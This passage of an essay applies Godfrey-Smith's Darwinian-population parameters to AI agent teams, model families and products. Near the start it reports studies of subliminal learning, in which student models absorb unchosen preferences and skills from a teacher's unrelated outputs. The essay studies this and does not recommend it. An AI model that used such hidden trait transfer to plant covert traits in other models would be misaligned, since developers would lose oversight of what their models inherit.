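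*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 paper that includes tests of 30 favourite colours, found that a student model can pick up a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. In such cases the teacher clearly influences the student, but fidelity is low.

Kinship between the models makes a large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested animal preferences in two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much its probability of naming that animal rose in those runs:

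| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. Such small effects are easy to miss, which may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse.

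Researchers also disagree about the role of the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so low-rank fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

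Skills can also be passed on this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that counted letters in words with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. A student model built on the same base got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it stayed far below its teacher. The control student scored 26.6%. A student from a different model family showed almost no gain, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

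In ordinary distillation, the teacher's text contains plenty of the behaviour that developers want to pass on, and a student from another model family can learn it from there. These experiments all deliberately remove this route and measure what else the student inherits. They suggest that distillation passes on more of the teacher, including traits nobody chose, when the two models are closely related than when they are unrelated.

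### Scores for the ways of making a new model

No one has measured parent-offspring slopes for all the ways in which one model can give rise to another. But what passes from parent to offspring supports a rough ranking for accuracy:

| How the new model arises | What it inherits | H |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Everything in the weights | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Usually most abilities, with some deliberate changes | High |
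| Merging | A mixture of traits from several parents | Middle |
| Distillation from a close relative | What the examples contain, and some hidden traits | Middle |
| Distillation from an unrelated model | Mostly what the examples contain | Low to middle |
| Training a successor from scratch | Whatever its developers choose to reuse | Low |

An exact copy gets the highest score but adds no variation. Fine-tuning can score high and still add variation, since it preserves most of the parent and changes a little, much as reproduction with occasional mutations does. But a high score is not guaranteed. The students in the owl experiments were fine-tuned copies of a base model, and training them only on numbers drastically changed some of their preferences. In the animal tests, Qwen's share of proper one-word answers also fell from about 99% to about 50%.

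Merging models resembles sexual reproduction, as Laufer and colleagues note, though they found it much rarer than other ways of making a new model. A merged model can't match both parents where they differ, so it is fairer to compare it with their average. Even that comparison may fail, because averaging two sets of weights doesn't necessarily average the behaviour they produce. A successor trained from scratch scores low on fidelity unless its developers reuse a lot of the old model's output, and it may not count as an offspring.

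### Does a team inherit its division of labour?

A new agent team might perform like its parent because it has the same good members, just as a herd of fast animals produces another fast herd. Researchers can test whether it also inherits the organization by exchanging members between teams. Suppose team A solves 70 tasks and team B solves 50, and the offspring of each do about as well as their parents. Researchers then give team A's models the roles, instructions and rules for passing on work that team B uses. If the models still solve 70, the advantage lay in the members, whereas a drop to 50 would mean it lay in the organization. A result far from both would mean that the members and organization had come to fit each other, and that a new team needs to inherit the combination.

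How closely an offspring team resembles its parent depends on where the division of labour is stored. A team relaunched from its configuration file scores high on H, the fidelity of inheritance, if the file spells out who does what. But agents also develop habits while they work, as when a programmer learns to send risky changes to the reviewer early. A relaunch loses these habits unless someone writes them down, so teams that depend heavily on them should score lower. Passing on selected notes can preserve some habits, though errors may build up if each generation rewrites the notes.

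A fork of a running team scores close to 1 because it copies the team's habits, notes and unfinished work along with its roles. The two teams may later diverge as they take on different tasks. A team assembled from a catalogue gets no score because it has no parent team to resemble.

Some teams inherit a way of dividing the work rather than a fixed division. For example, the helpers that proved Fermat's Last Theorem claimed tasks as they went. If an operator launched another such team, each helper would probably end up with different tasks, but the team could divide the work just as well. Similarly, the evolved communities reach purple from many different starting mixtures. Researchers should therefore compare how well parent and offspring teams cover the necessary jobs, not only whether each agent does the same job as before.

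Bourrat would object that software outside the team does the copying. He calls a group "Darwinian-like" when its variation, inheritance and differences in fitness depend on external conditions, and "Darwinian" only when internal mechanisms produce them. One of his reasons is that inheritance imposed from outside may be only a by-product of the members, as with the deer. Exchanging members tests for that directly. If organization passes reliably from one team to the next and affects how well the teams do, their dependence on outside software is no more reason to lower H than a virus's dependence on its host cell.

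A copied AI product also scores high at first, since it begins with the same model, instructions and tools. The score falls if the provider changes most of these for the new customers. A new branch of a model family scores low as a collective because it doesn't inherit the old family's range of variants, even though it may closely resemble the one model that founded it.

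## Intrinsic character: whether success comes from what the collective is like

Intrinsic dependence (S) is how far differences in reproduction come from what the reproducers are like in themselves. Godfrey-Smith explains it with two nearly identical animals, one of which is killed by lightning before it breeds while the other has a large family. An object's intrinsic properties are those that don't depend on the existence and arrangement of other objects, so the length of an animal's legs is intrinsic but its distance from a lightning strike is not.

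The philosopher Michael Scriven described a similar pair of twins in 1959, and many others have since used them to discuss what fitness is. Sober (2019) argues in *Fitness and the Twins* that evolutionary theory can leave open whether the twins are equally fit, because it is about the fitness of traits, not of individuals. S also describes a whole population, so one lightning strike hardly lowers it, but S is low if accidents or surroundings account for most of the differences in reproduction.

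### What selection on location can build

One possible consequence of low S is drift. If success depends mostly on accidents, the population's make-up changes at random. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks the difference between drift and selection is better described by continuous parameters such as S than as a contrast between opposing forces.

If success depends on location, the results are less random but still limited. Brushtail possums are usually born near where their parents were born, so a possum on a good hillside tends to have offspring there too. Location varies, passes from parent to offspring and affects reproduction, which satisfies all three conditions for natural selection. But the only result is that more possums live on the good hillside. As Godfrey-Smith puts it, "other than this physical wandering, not much can happen". This is why S needs to be scored separately from fidelity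 of inheritance.

Location also largely determines which of an embryo's cells join the germ line. *Proximal visceral endoderm and extraembryonic ectoderm* reports a direct test in mice, in which researchers moved small groups of cells that included germ cell precursors to a distant part of other embryos. After three days, the transplanted cells had produced no germ cells and had become part of other structures. The researchers made only four such transplants, but the results suggest that location still matters after a cell has started to become a germ cell.

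An AI product can have a good location too. If a phone maker preinstalls an assistant and every later version derived from it, this family of assistants will spread. But a worse assistant would have spread about as well if the phone maker had preinstalled it instead, so this kind of spread does little to make assistants better.

### Rats, grebes and beavers

Sterelny is not convinced that intrinsic character is important in itself, and he doubts that the concept is clear. A rat's food preferences depend partly on its genes, but also on its mother and early experience. Godfrey-Smith replies that the preferences are intrinsic even if some of their causes are not. The same answer works for language models, whose abilities are in their weights even though people wrote the text they learned from.

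Courtship is a harder case for Godfrey-Smith. Great crested grebes perform elaborate displays in pairs, and Sterelny thinks that neither bird probably has a plan of the whole routine. Each bird's move triggers the other's next move, so a male can't perform even his own half if his partner makes the wrong moves. Godfrey-Smith concedes that in such a case the ability to produce the male display is not intrinsic to the male. Instead, he has a set of rules, such as "if I see move 1, I do move 2". Evolution has built one set in males and a matching set in females.

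Sterelny's strongest examples are things that animals build. Some early beavers left more young because their dams were deeper or their lodges resisted attack better. Living in a good lodge is not an intrinsic feature of a beaver, yet selection on such differences led to today's elaborate lodges. Termites likewise owe much of their success to their mounds and to their relations with other termites. Sterelny therefore distinguishes relations that happen to an animal from those it makes and maintains.

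Godfrey-Smith's reply does not discuss beavers or termites, but its remarks on courtship suggest an answer. A beaver's tendency to build well is intrinsic, even though the lodge is not. The difference in reproduction can be traced back to the beavers if good builders have more young because of their lodges, but not if some beavers just happen to move into better lodges. So whether favourable surroundings lower S depends on what caused them. This answer keeps S while accepting Sterelny's distinction.

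Sterelny himself thinks that S captures something real. Selection can only build on traits that develop reliably, and animals usually control what happens inside their bodies much better than what happens outside. For him, the important question is whether parents and offspring resemble each other for internal reasons. If two generations of an AI product are both popular because the provider copied a good set of instructions, selection has much to build on. It has little if they are popular because both appear at the top of the same menu.

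### Ants and acacias

Bullhorn acacias provide the ants that guard them with hollow thorns to nest in, nectar, and small, nutritious growths on their leaves, which the ants feed to their larvae. *A Specialist Herbivore Uses Chemical Camouflage* reports that, in return, the ants swarm out to bite and sting almost anything that touches the tree and clear away plants that grow too close. In the 1960s Janzen removed the ants from acacias of one species and found that the trees could not survive without them.

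*Host Plant Use by Competing Acacia-Ants* notes that some ant species use what the tree provides without protecting it in return. Godfrey-Smith mentions one that removes nearly all of its tree's side buds, which effectively sterilizes the tree.

Sterelny uses the partnership to challenge the whole framework, because the tree and its ants look like one well-adapted thing but don't reproduce as one. One colony may replace another in the same tree, and colonies of several species sometimes share a tree. He sees two ways to describe this in terms of Darwinian populations and finds neither satisfactory. If we follow the ants and the trees separately, we have two paradigm Darwinian populations, but we leave out what the ants do for the tree, which is the reason their behaviour evolved. If we follow the combination, we include that effect, but we have to say that a marginal Darwinian population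 produced a complex adaptation.

He prefers a different model for such cases, in which genes are replicators and build "vehicles" that affect how often the genes are copied. A vehicle doesn't have to reproduce, so a tree with its ants can be one.

Godfrey-Smith chooses to follow the ants and the trees separately, and he adds a distinction to make this work. An origin explanation tells us how a population came to contain a certain kind of thing at all, whereas a distribution explanation takes the existing kinds for granted and tells us why some are more common than others. Origin explanations can be direct or co-evolutionary:

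- In a direct origin explanation, one Darwinian population changes until new kinds of individuals appear in it.
- In a co-evolutionary origin explanation, two or more Darwinian populations change, and their members interact to produce something new that need not be a Darwinian individual.

The partnership between acacias and ants has a co-evolutionary origin. So does the grebes' courtship display, since no single bird produces all of it. The partnership between bobtail squid and the bacteria that provide them with light also has a co-evolutionary origin. Each young squid picks up its bacteria, usually about six to twelve cells, from the seawater, so no earlier squid-bacteria pair is the parent of the new one.

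A co-evolved combination can later become a Darwinian individual, as happened with the ancestors of our own cells. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* suggests judging how close a partnership is to this by whether the partners share an interest by necessity or only by contingency, in which case they can still withdraw at some stage. The interest that acacias and ants share seems contingent, because although the two may be unable to live apart, they separate whenever they reproduce. If they came to reproduce together, Godfrey-Smith would expect the combination to evolve more complex adaptations than it has now.

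Godfrey-Smith's answer fits the facts, but it requires accepting Sterelny's point that a complex, well-adapted whole can arise even if no population of such wholes has ever evolved by selection.

A collective can depend on a partner without scoring low on S. An acacia's success depends on its ants, which are not part of the tree, but S for acacias can still be high if trees with better thorns and more food keep better ants. It would be low if a tree's success depended mainly on which colony happened to arrive. Likewise, a language model may spread because other companies' coding tools use it, and this counts towards its S if those companies chose it for how well it writes code.

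### Estimating S from differences in success

One way to estimate S is to calculate how much of the variance in reproductive success internal traits explain. Take four invented AI products:

| Capability | Default placement | New users (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 10 |
| High | No | 14 |
| Low | Yes | 50 |
| High | Yes | 54 |

Gaining users is growth, not reproduction, so suppose that the number of other companies that license and adapt each product is proportional to its number of users. The number of users can then stand in for the number of offspring.

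The four products average 32, with a variance of 404. Low-capability products average 30 and high-capability ones average 34, each 2 away from the overall average, so capability explains 2² = 4 of the variance. Products without default placement average 12 and those with it average 52, each 20 away, so placement explains 20² = 400. S is therefore 4/404, or about 1%.

Like heritability, S describes a particular population at a particular time, so a low S here doesn't mean users are indifferent to capability. When rival models are almost equally good, S can be low even though users would quickly abandon a bad one. If the more capable products gained 40,000 extra users instead of 4,000, capability would explain half the variance. If we compare only the two products without default placement, capability explains all of the difference.

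The estimate also assumes that placement doesn't depend on capability. If phone makers always gave the default to the best product, placement would be more like a beaver's lodge. The weaker product would gain 10,000 users and the stronger one 54,000, and the whole difference would come from capability.

S also rises if we count the firm and its distribution as part of the unit. If the firm owns the phone's operating system, default placement is internal to the larger unit, and internal differences explain all 404. If the firm rents the placement from another company, part of the cause is still outside the unit. But the larger unit also has to reproduce, and a firm that spins off a product for lawyers rarely creates a second firm with its own operating system. It is therefore doubtful that the larger unit has any offspring.

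### When luck explains most of the variance

The variance estimate may give even biological organisms low scores for intrinsic character. Snyder and Ellner's *Pluck or Luck* (2018) divided the variance in lifetime reproductive success between traits and luck, using theoretical models and two empirical case studies. Luck usually dominated, even when individuals differed substantially in ways that affected their expected success. The exceptions were cases where something greatly reduced the effects of luck, such as when individuals varied little in how long they could reproduce. Even the part that traits explain may not all be intrinsic in Godfrey-Smith's sense, since *The natural history of luck*, by Hernández, Ellner and colleagues, counts microhabitat as one of the ways individuals differ.

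By this measure, many ordinary plants and animals would score low on S, although selection has clearly built complex adaptations in them. A small advantage can matter because luck averages out in a large population. Suppose a variant leaves 2.1 offspring on average instead of 2, and luck adds a variance of 4 in offspring number. When half the population has the variant, its advantage explains only about 0.06% of the total variance. But if offspring always inherit the variant, its numbers grow by 5% relative to its rivals' each generation. In a very large population, it would rise from 1% to about 57% in 100 generations.

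With only 20 members, chance could easily eliminate the same variant. A low S is therefore a more serious handicap for AI products, which are few, than for bacteria. Default placement is worse than luck in one respect, because it favours the same product every time and so doesn't average out.

A single number can also hide important differences. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, raises this objection to several of the other parameters. She imagines one population in which small changes in traits have moderately smooth effects on fitness throughout, and another in which half the changes have no effect and the rest have erratic ones. Both could get the same average score for smoothness (C) but evolve very differently. Scoring C only as "high" or "low" would not help, because it isn't obvious which population should get which label.

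S has the same problem, because its average could be the same whether capability matters moderately to every customer or is decisive for programmers and irrelevant to people who use whatever came with their phone. In the second case, selection could steadily improve products for programmers, and the average would conceal this. It is better to estimate S separately for each group of customers.

### Eight versions of the same music market

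A real market runs only once, so it is hard to know whether the winner would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

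Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this larger group at random into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. A song was the same in every world, so differences in its success between worlds could not come from the song.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among participants who chose independently. Success was also harder to predict. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the experiment where the site listed songs in order of downloads, which made other people's choices more conspicuous, than in the one where it displayed them in a random grid.

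Quality still affected a song's success. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's popularity among the independent participants, and found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market share, because a good song could be a moderate success in one world and a huge hit in another.

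This measure of quality also reflects the tastes participants already had, so it is not purely intrinsic. But it separates a song's appeal to this audience from the influence of other listeners. A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed people false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

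Model-sharing platforms also display download counts. The few children of Granite 3.1 that had children of their own may have been better models, or they may have attracted attention early and kept it. We can't tell which from the family tree alone, and a very unequal market is not evidence that S is high.

Social influence may be weaker or stronger in AI than in the experiment. Developers can test a model on their own task before they build on it, which should help good models. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and media attention. A popular model may also attract more tutorials and compatible software, so choosing it can be sensible even if another model is slightly better.

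### Why people choose a model or product

People have many reasons for adopting an AI system, and these affect S differently:

| Reason | Where the difference lies | Does it count towards S? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In the model, instructions and tools | Yes |
| Price | Partly in the model, since a smaller one costs less to run, and partly in what the provider is willing to lose | Partly |
| Bundling or default placement | In the provider's other products and its contracts | Only if better products earn the placement |
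| Habit | In the users | Only if the product's own qualities formed the habit |
| Popularity | In other people's choices | Only as far as quality caused the popularity |

A provider could separate these causes by changing one at a time. In the invented example, removing the more capable product's default placement would cut its new users from 54,000 to 14,000, while replacing its model with the weaker one would cut them only to 50,000. Asking users why they chose a product would be less reliable, since someone who has never tried another assistant can't say much about how the products compare.

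The provider should also track users over time. People may first open an assistant because it is the default, but still use it six months later because it is good. If other companies copy products that keep their users, S for reproduction could be higher than an estimate based only on new users.

An AI product whose users mostly come through defaults or bundles should therefore score low on S, and one that customers choose after comparing several should score in the middle or higher. Models with downloadable weights seem to belong in the middle, because developers can compare them directly but also care about licences, which are legal permissions rather than features of the weights. A whole branch of a model family scores low because its growth depends heavily on the group that maintains it. These scores are judgements about how people choose, and experiments like the one above could change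 them.

### Why people reuse a team's configuration

A configuration for an agent team can spread because it produces good results or because it comes as a template with popular software. Counting copies does not distinguish these two causes. Suppose 1,000 operators start with the template and 100 start with an alternative that someone shared. Three months later, 300 operators still launch teams from the template and 60 from the alternative. The template has five times as many users, but only 30% of those who tried it kept it, compared with 60% for the alternative.

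Even this comparison could mislead, because people who look for an alternative may be more committed from the start. The software's developers could solve this by giving each new operator one of the two configurations at random. If operators then keep both equally often, the template's lead came from its position. Both groups also need similar tasks, or a configuration could look good only because its operators had easy work.

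Agent teams have an advantage here over plants and animals because operators can deliberately reduce the role of luck. Suppose a program tests many configurations and copies those with the highest scores. Internal differences between the configurations contribute 16 to the variance in scores, and luck in a single run contributes another 16, so internal differences explain half the variance. If the program averages ten runs of each configuration, luck contributes only 1.6, and internal differences explain about 91%.

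A team should score low on S if people reuse its configuration mainly because it came with the software. It should score high if operators copy it after repeated tests on the same tasks, even if a program makes every copy. Many teams probably fall in between, because operators start from a template and keep the changes that seem to help.

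## Putting the scores together: profiles of teams, families and products

An agent team's scores depend on how its operator launches it, and a product's scores depend on how its provider copies it. To compare them, we have to choose one way of reproducing for each. In the table below, the team is one that its operator relaunches from a single configuration file, which only the lead agent can edit. The model family is a new branch started from one checkpoint, and the product is a copy that the provider sells and updates separately. Each AI score comes with a short reason and a confidence level.

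| | Agent team | Model family | AI product | Human | Aspen grove (one new shoot) | Buffalo herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | High: one file founds the team (firm) | High: one checkpoint founds the branch (firm) | Middle: the parts arrive working, but customers' history stays behind (fair) | High | Middle | Low |
| **G** | High: only the lead can edit the file (fair) | Middle: most variants come from the base model, but almost any can have offspring (fair) | High: the provider copies a master version (fair) | High | Middle | Low |
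| **I** | Middle: some roles are essential and others add little (fair) | Low: each variant works without the rest (firm) | Middle: the product needs its model, but the model can work elsewhere (fair) | High | High | Low |
| **H** | High: the file records who does what (fair) | Low: the branch does not inherit the family's range of variants (fair) | High at first: the copy has the same model, instructions and tools (fair) | High | High | Low |
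| **S** | Middle: operators start from templates but keep what works (weak) | Low: growth depends on the group that maintains the branch (weak) | Low to middle: defaults and bundles bring many users (weak) | Middle to high | Middle | Low |

"Firm" means anyone could check the score by looking at how the system works. "Fair" means the score rests on partial evidence or common practice, and "weak" means it is an informed guess.

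The biological scores for B, G and I come from Godfrey-Smith's second diagram, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them. That diagram has no axes for H and S, so those scores are judgements. For example, a new aspen shoot has nearly the same genes as its neighbours, but its success depends partly on where it comes up. A new buffalo herd resembles the old one mainly because its individual buffalo resemble those in the old herd.

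The aspen column describes a single shoot because that is what Godfrey-Smith scored. A whole grove that grew from a seed began as one cell, so it would score 1 for bottleneck, but its cells may be far from uniform. Godfrey-Smith notes that cells in distant parts of a grove may have last shared an ancestor many thousands of years ago. The effect of a bottleneck therefore also depends on how long the collective has been growing since. The same should be true of an agent team that runs for a year before anyone relaunches it.

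### Which AI scores rest on measurement

The integration score for teams has the best evidence, because researchers have removed members from working teams and compared teams with single agents. The bottleneck scores for teams and families are firm because one can count the files or checkpoints. But the high H for teams is an inference from the file's contents, not a measured slope. All five product scores are judgements, and so are all three AI scores for S.

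Researchers have measured inheritance between individual models, though not between whole branches. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' public descriptions. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) compared their weights and found that the further apart two models are on a family tree, the more their weights tend to differ. The method can therefore reconstruct missing family trees, which is useful because over 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no record of their origins. These results are good evidence that a model's weights carry traces of its ancestry, but they don't show that it inherits abilities equally reliably.

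The low scores for H and S in the table are for the branch. If we treat the models themselves as the reproducers instead, H is usually high and S is in the middle, but there is little for B, G and I to measure.

### The nearest living likenesses

The agent team is most like *Volvox carteri*, an alga that also scores high on bottleneck and germ-soma separation and in the middle on integration. The likeness fails because a *Volvox* reproductive cell grows into the next colony, whereas a lead agent only edits the file from which software builds the next team. An operator can also easily copy an agent into another team, but *Volvox* swimming cells cannot join other colonies.

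**The model family is most like a strawberry patch that began with one plant.** Both have a single founder, and their members can survive without one another. But a strawberry plant moved to a new garden will produce a patch much like the old one without further help, while a checkpoint won't produce medical and legal variants unless developers decide to make them.

**The AI product is most like a Red Delicious apple tree.** According to Godfrey-Smith, every Red Delicious tree derives from one tree in Iowa. Growers propagate the variety by grafting it, usually onto the roots of another variety, much as a provider builds instructions and tools around a model that also has other uses. But a tree normally keeps its roots for life, whereas a provider can replace a product's model in an afternoon. Another difference is that any healthy branch of the tree can supply a cutting, while most of a product's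 conversations contribute nothing to its offspring.

### Why a ranking needs a rule

Some pairs in the table are easy to rank. The agent team scores at least as high as the model family and the product on every parameter. It scores higher than the model family on four of them, so it is closer than the family to a paradigm case under any sensible way of combining the scores.

The family and the product are harder to rank. The family is higher on B, but the product is higher on G, I and H. Someone who wants to say which is the better Darwinian individual has to decide how much each parameter counts. Two invented profiles show how much depends on that decision:

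| Profile | B | G | I | H | S | Average | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

X scores higher than Y on the first four parameters and has the higher average, but Y scores higher on S, and its lowest score is higher than X's lowest.

Even a plain average involves a choice of weights, because it gives each of the five parameters 20%. If S had 40% and the other four had 15% each, X and Y would tie at 0.56, and any greater weight on S would put Y ahead.

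Averaging also requires the distances between scores to be meaningful, but Godfrey-Smith's fractions stand only for low, intermediate and high. Even if low is 0 and high is 1, the scheme doesn't determine the value of intermediate, and that value can change which candidate ranks higher. Suppose one candidate is intermediate on three parameters and another is high on one and low on two. The first has the higher total if intermediate is 0.5 (1.5 to 1), but the lower total if it is 0.3 (0.9 to 1).

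### Can one parameter make up for another?

Averaging assumes that a surplus on any parameter makes up for an equal shortfall on any other. This is hard to believe of H and S. By the breeder's equation, even strong selection produces no evolutionary change if heritability is zero. And if luck alone decides which teams an operator copies, the copied teams will on average be no better than the rest, however closely their offspring resemble them. Multiplying H and S therefore fits better than adding them. H × S is 0.18 for X and 0.30 for Y.

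Ranking by the weakest score assumes that high scores can't make up for a low one. Y would still score 0.5 if its integration stayed the same and its other four scores rose to 1. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) consider biofilms, which are communities of microbes living together, good candidates for biological individuals. Biofilms have repeatable life cycles, their cells interact in many ways and exchange DNA, and what happens to a biofilm affects its cells and genes as a unit. But biofilms have no reproductive bottleneck, so the weakest-score rule would put them at the bottom. Ereshefsky and Pedroso conclude that Godfrey-Smith's account is too restrictive.

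Ereshefsky and Pedroso also say that biofilms don't stand in parent-offspring relations, which weakens the example as an objection to the rule. Something can be a biological individual in another sense, such as by working as a unit, without being a reproducer. Biofilms may therefore show that there is more than one kind of individual, rather than that good integration makes up for a missing bottleneck.

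Clarke (2013) gives a better reason to allow some compensation. She examines six properties that biologists have used to define individuals, including sex, bottlenecks, germ-soma separation and immune response, and argues that they apply to different sets of things. The choice matters in practice because scientists who use different definitions can make different predictions about whether a trait will become more common.

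Her alternative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* explains, is to ask what a thing's mechanisms do. Policing mechanisms reduce selection among its parts, while demarcating mechanisms maintain or increase selection among the wholes. An individual needs both kinds, but no particular mechanism is essential. The encyclopedia suggests that in biofilms, DNA exchange might serve the same function as a bottleneck does elsewhere.

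On this view, B and G can partly substitute for each other, because both reduce selection among the parts. Even if an agent team has a wide bottleneck between generations, its operator can limit competition among the members by controlling whose notes pass through. But a one-founder bottleneck also turns variation within wholes into variation between them, which germ-soma separation doesn't do by itself, so a high G can make up for only part of a low B.

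One could try to build these points into a formula by taking the better of B and G and multiplying it by the other three scores. The four rules then divide evenly:

| Rule | X | Y | Winner | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.68 | 0.58 | X | Any parameter can make up for any other |
| Weakest score | 0.2 | 0.5 | Y | No parameter can make up for another |
| Product of all five | 0.078 | 0.063 | X | High scores can help, but nothing makes up for a zero |
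| Better of B and G, times I, H and S | 0.097 | 0.105 | Y | B and G can replace each other, but nothing makes up for a zero in I, H or S |

The last rule is the closest to the biology, but it still goes too far by treating B and G as complete substitutes. There is also little evidence that integration should be multiplied by the other scores. X and Y score close together under both this rule and the plain product. If X's score for S were 0.16 instead of 0.2, Y would score higher than X on the plain product as well, and nobody can estimate S for an AI system that precisely.

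Using fewer parameters doesn't remove the problem. The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann define organisms by high cooperation and low conflict among their parts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses this as a ratio of the two. A group with cooperation of 0.9 and conflict of 0.3 has a ratio of 3, but so does a group with cooperation of 0.3 and conflict of 0.1, whose parts barely work together.

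Anyone who ranks AI systems by a single number should therefore name the rule and publish the profile beside the result. The best rule also depends on the purpose. H and S matter most for predicting whether selection among whole teams will soon improve them. B and G are the first parameters to check when the concern is whether agents will start competing inside a team.

### One team design, two changes

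A profile can also show the effects of a design change. Suppose the operator of the agent team in the table redesigns it so that every agent's memories pass to the next team. Later, the operator also lets other teams reuse the team's members one at a time.

| | Original design | After copying all memories | After also reusing single members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | High | Low | Low |
| **G** | High | Low | Low |
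| **I** | Middle | Middle, perhaps rising | Middle, probably falling |
| **H** | High | Close to 1 | Falling |
| **S** | Middle | Middle | Probably falling |

Copying all memories lowers B because almost nothing stays behind. It lowers G because any agent, not just the lead, can now influence the next team through its notes. H rises because the new team inherits habits that were not in the configuration file. Integration (I) may rise slowly if the members adapt to one another over several generations. S need not change, because the memories are part of the team. The new profile is low on B and G and in the middle on I, which is where Godfrey-Smith put the sponge.

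This change gives the new team more knowledge at the start, but it also keeps the unhelpful notes that a relaunch would have removed.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system that goes further and pools the experience of a whole group. It gives each parent agent the records of what all the parents did. Each agent reflects on these records and uses them to change its own code, and the changed agents form the offspring group. A trick that one agent discovered is thus available to all the others at once, much as cells in a biofilm can acquire DNA from their neighbours. A habit could therefore spread beyond one agent, unlike the grapevine's mutation, which is confined to one layer. But the agents change their code in different ways, so the group doesn't become uniform.

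Reusing single members instead lowers H, because a new team may get its planner from one team and its reviewer from another. It then has several partial parents and doesn't closely resemble any of them. B and G are already low, though G would have fallen at this point if the operator had made this change first. If operators end up choosing every member separately, the new team has no parent and H no longer applies. Integration will probably fall too, since operators will prefer agents that work well with anyone.

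S falls for the team because an outstanding programmer no longer gives it an advantage once its rivals can all copy that programmer. The teams become more alike in quality, so luck and placement explain more of the remaining differences in how often operators copy them. S rises for the agents themselves, because a good agent can spread even if its team fails. This reverses de-Darwinizing, since the agents again evolve in their own right while the team's scores move closer to the buffalo herd's.

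An operator can limit this loss by deciding what members take with them. In *EvoTeam* (2026), agents learn skills they can use in any team, but the rules for handing work between agents stay with the team that developed them. The system also looks for handoffs in which information went missing or the rules didn't match the agents' responsibilities, and updates the rules. The team can therefore pass on some of its organization even though its members' skills spread elsewhere.

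A widely available tool works more like the end of the sequence. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which one lead agent starts several others to work on a programming project. Only the lead can add members, and new members don't receive its conversation history. The lead only enlarges its own team, however, so these features only resemble a high G and a high B. The software writes a file describing the team when a session starts, overwrites any changes the user makes to it, and deletes it when the session ends, so there is no saved team to copy.

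The user can save an individual role, such as a security reviewer, and reuse it in other projects and teams. Anthropic also lets an agent in that role keep a folder of notes between conversations when it works as an ordinary helper outside a team. At the start of a conversation, the agent automatically loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, whichever comes first, so it gets a partial fresh start. In this tool, then, roles can have descendants but teams can't, so if selection improves anything, it will be a role such as the reviewer rather than the team.

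### Variation, competition and Matthewson's proposal

Even if agent teams scored 1 on all five parameters, they would stop evolving once every company used the same configuration, because no inherited differences would be left.

Variation alone isn't enough either. Suppose a hundred companies have different configurations, but each can afford only one team and relaunches its own every month. Every team has exactly one successor, so next year's mix of configurations will match today's. A better configuration can spread only if another company copies it, which means replacing that company's own configuration. If companies could afford more teams every month, the better configuration could gain a larger share without displacing any others, but only until the money or the computers ran out.

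It can also be hard to tell which members of a population compete with each other. In his review of Godfrey-Smith's book, Sterelny points out that when competition is strong throughout a population, one member's advantage affects all the others. But a tree in a large forest competes only with its neighbours, which compete with their own neighbours, and two trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other. AI products may form similar chains. A legal assistant competes with a general assistant, which competes with a coding assistant, but lawyers and programmers rarely choose between the legal assistant and the coding assistant.

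The philosopher John Matthewson proposes a way to tighten this part of the scheme. His *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* keeps competition for reproduction as one criterion for a paradigm population and adds another, which he adapts from the biologist Alan Templeton's idea of exchangeability. Two organisms are ecologically exchangeable to the extent that they can fill the same role, so that the descendants of one could take the place of the other's. Competition alone is not enough. Desert ants and rodents compete for the same seeds, but they don't form one evolving population, because an ant's descendants won't take over a rodent's way of life.

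For AI systems, this would mean sorting the candidates before scoring them. A small model that runs on a phone and a large one that needs a data centre may belong to one family and compete for the same development budget. But a phone can't run the large model, and the small model can't do the large one's hardest work. By Matthewson's criteria, they would fit poorly in a single paradigm population. Researchers should estimate H and S separately for phone models and data-centre models, because an improved model in one group is unlikely to replace one in the other.

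## Does a graded scale tell us more than yes or no?

Lewontin's three conditions already give a yes-or-no test for natural selection. Agent configurations pass if they vary and operators copy them more often when they work well. The cells of a worker ant also pass, though they will never evolve anything complicated. A profile with five scores takes far more work, so it is worth having only if it provides information the test doesn't.

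### Reasons to grade

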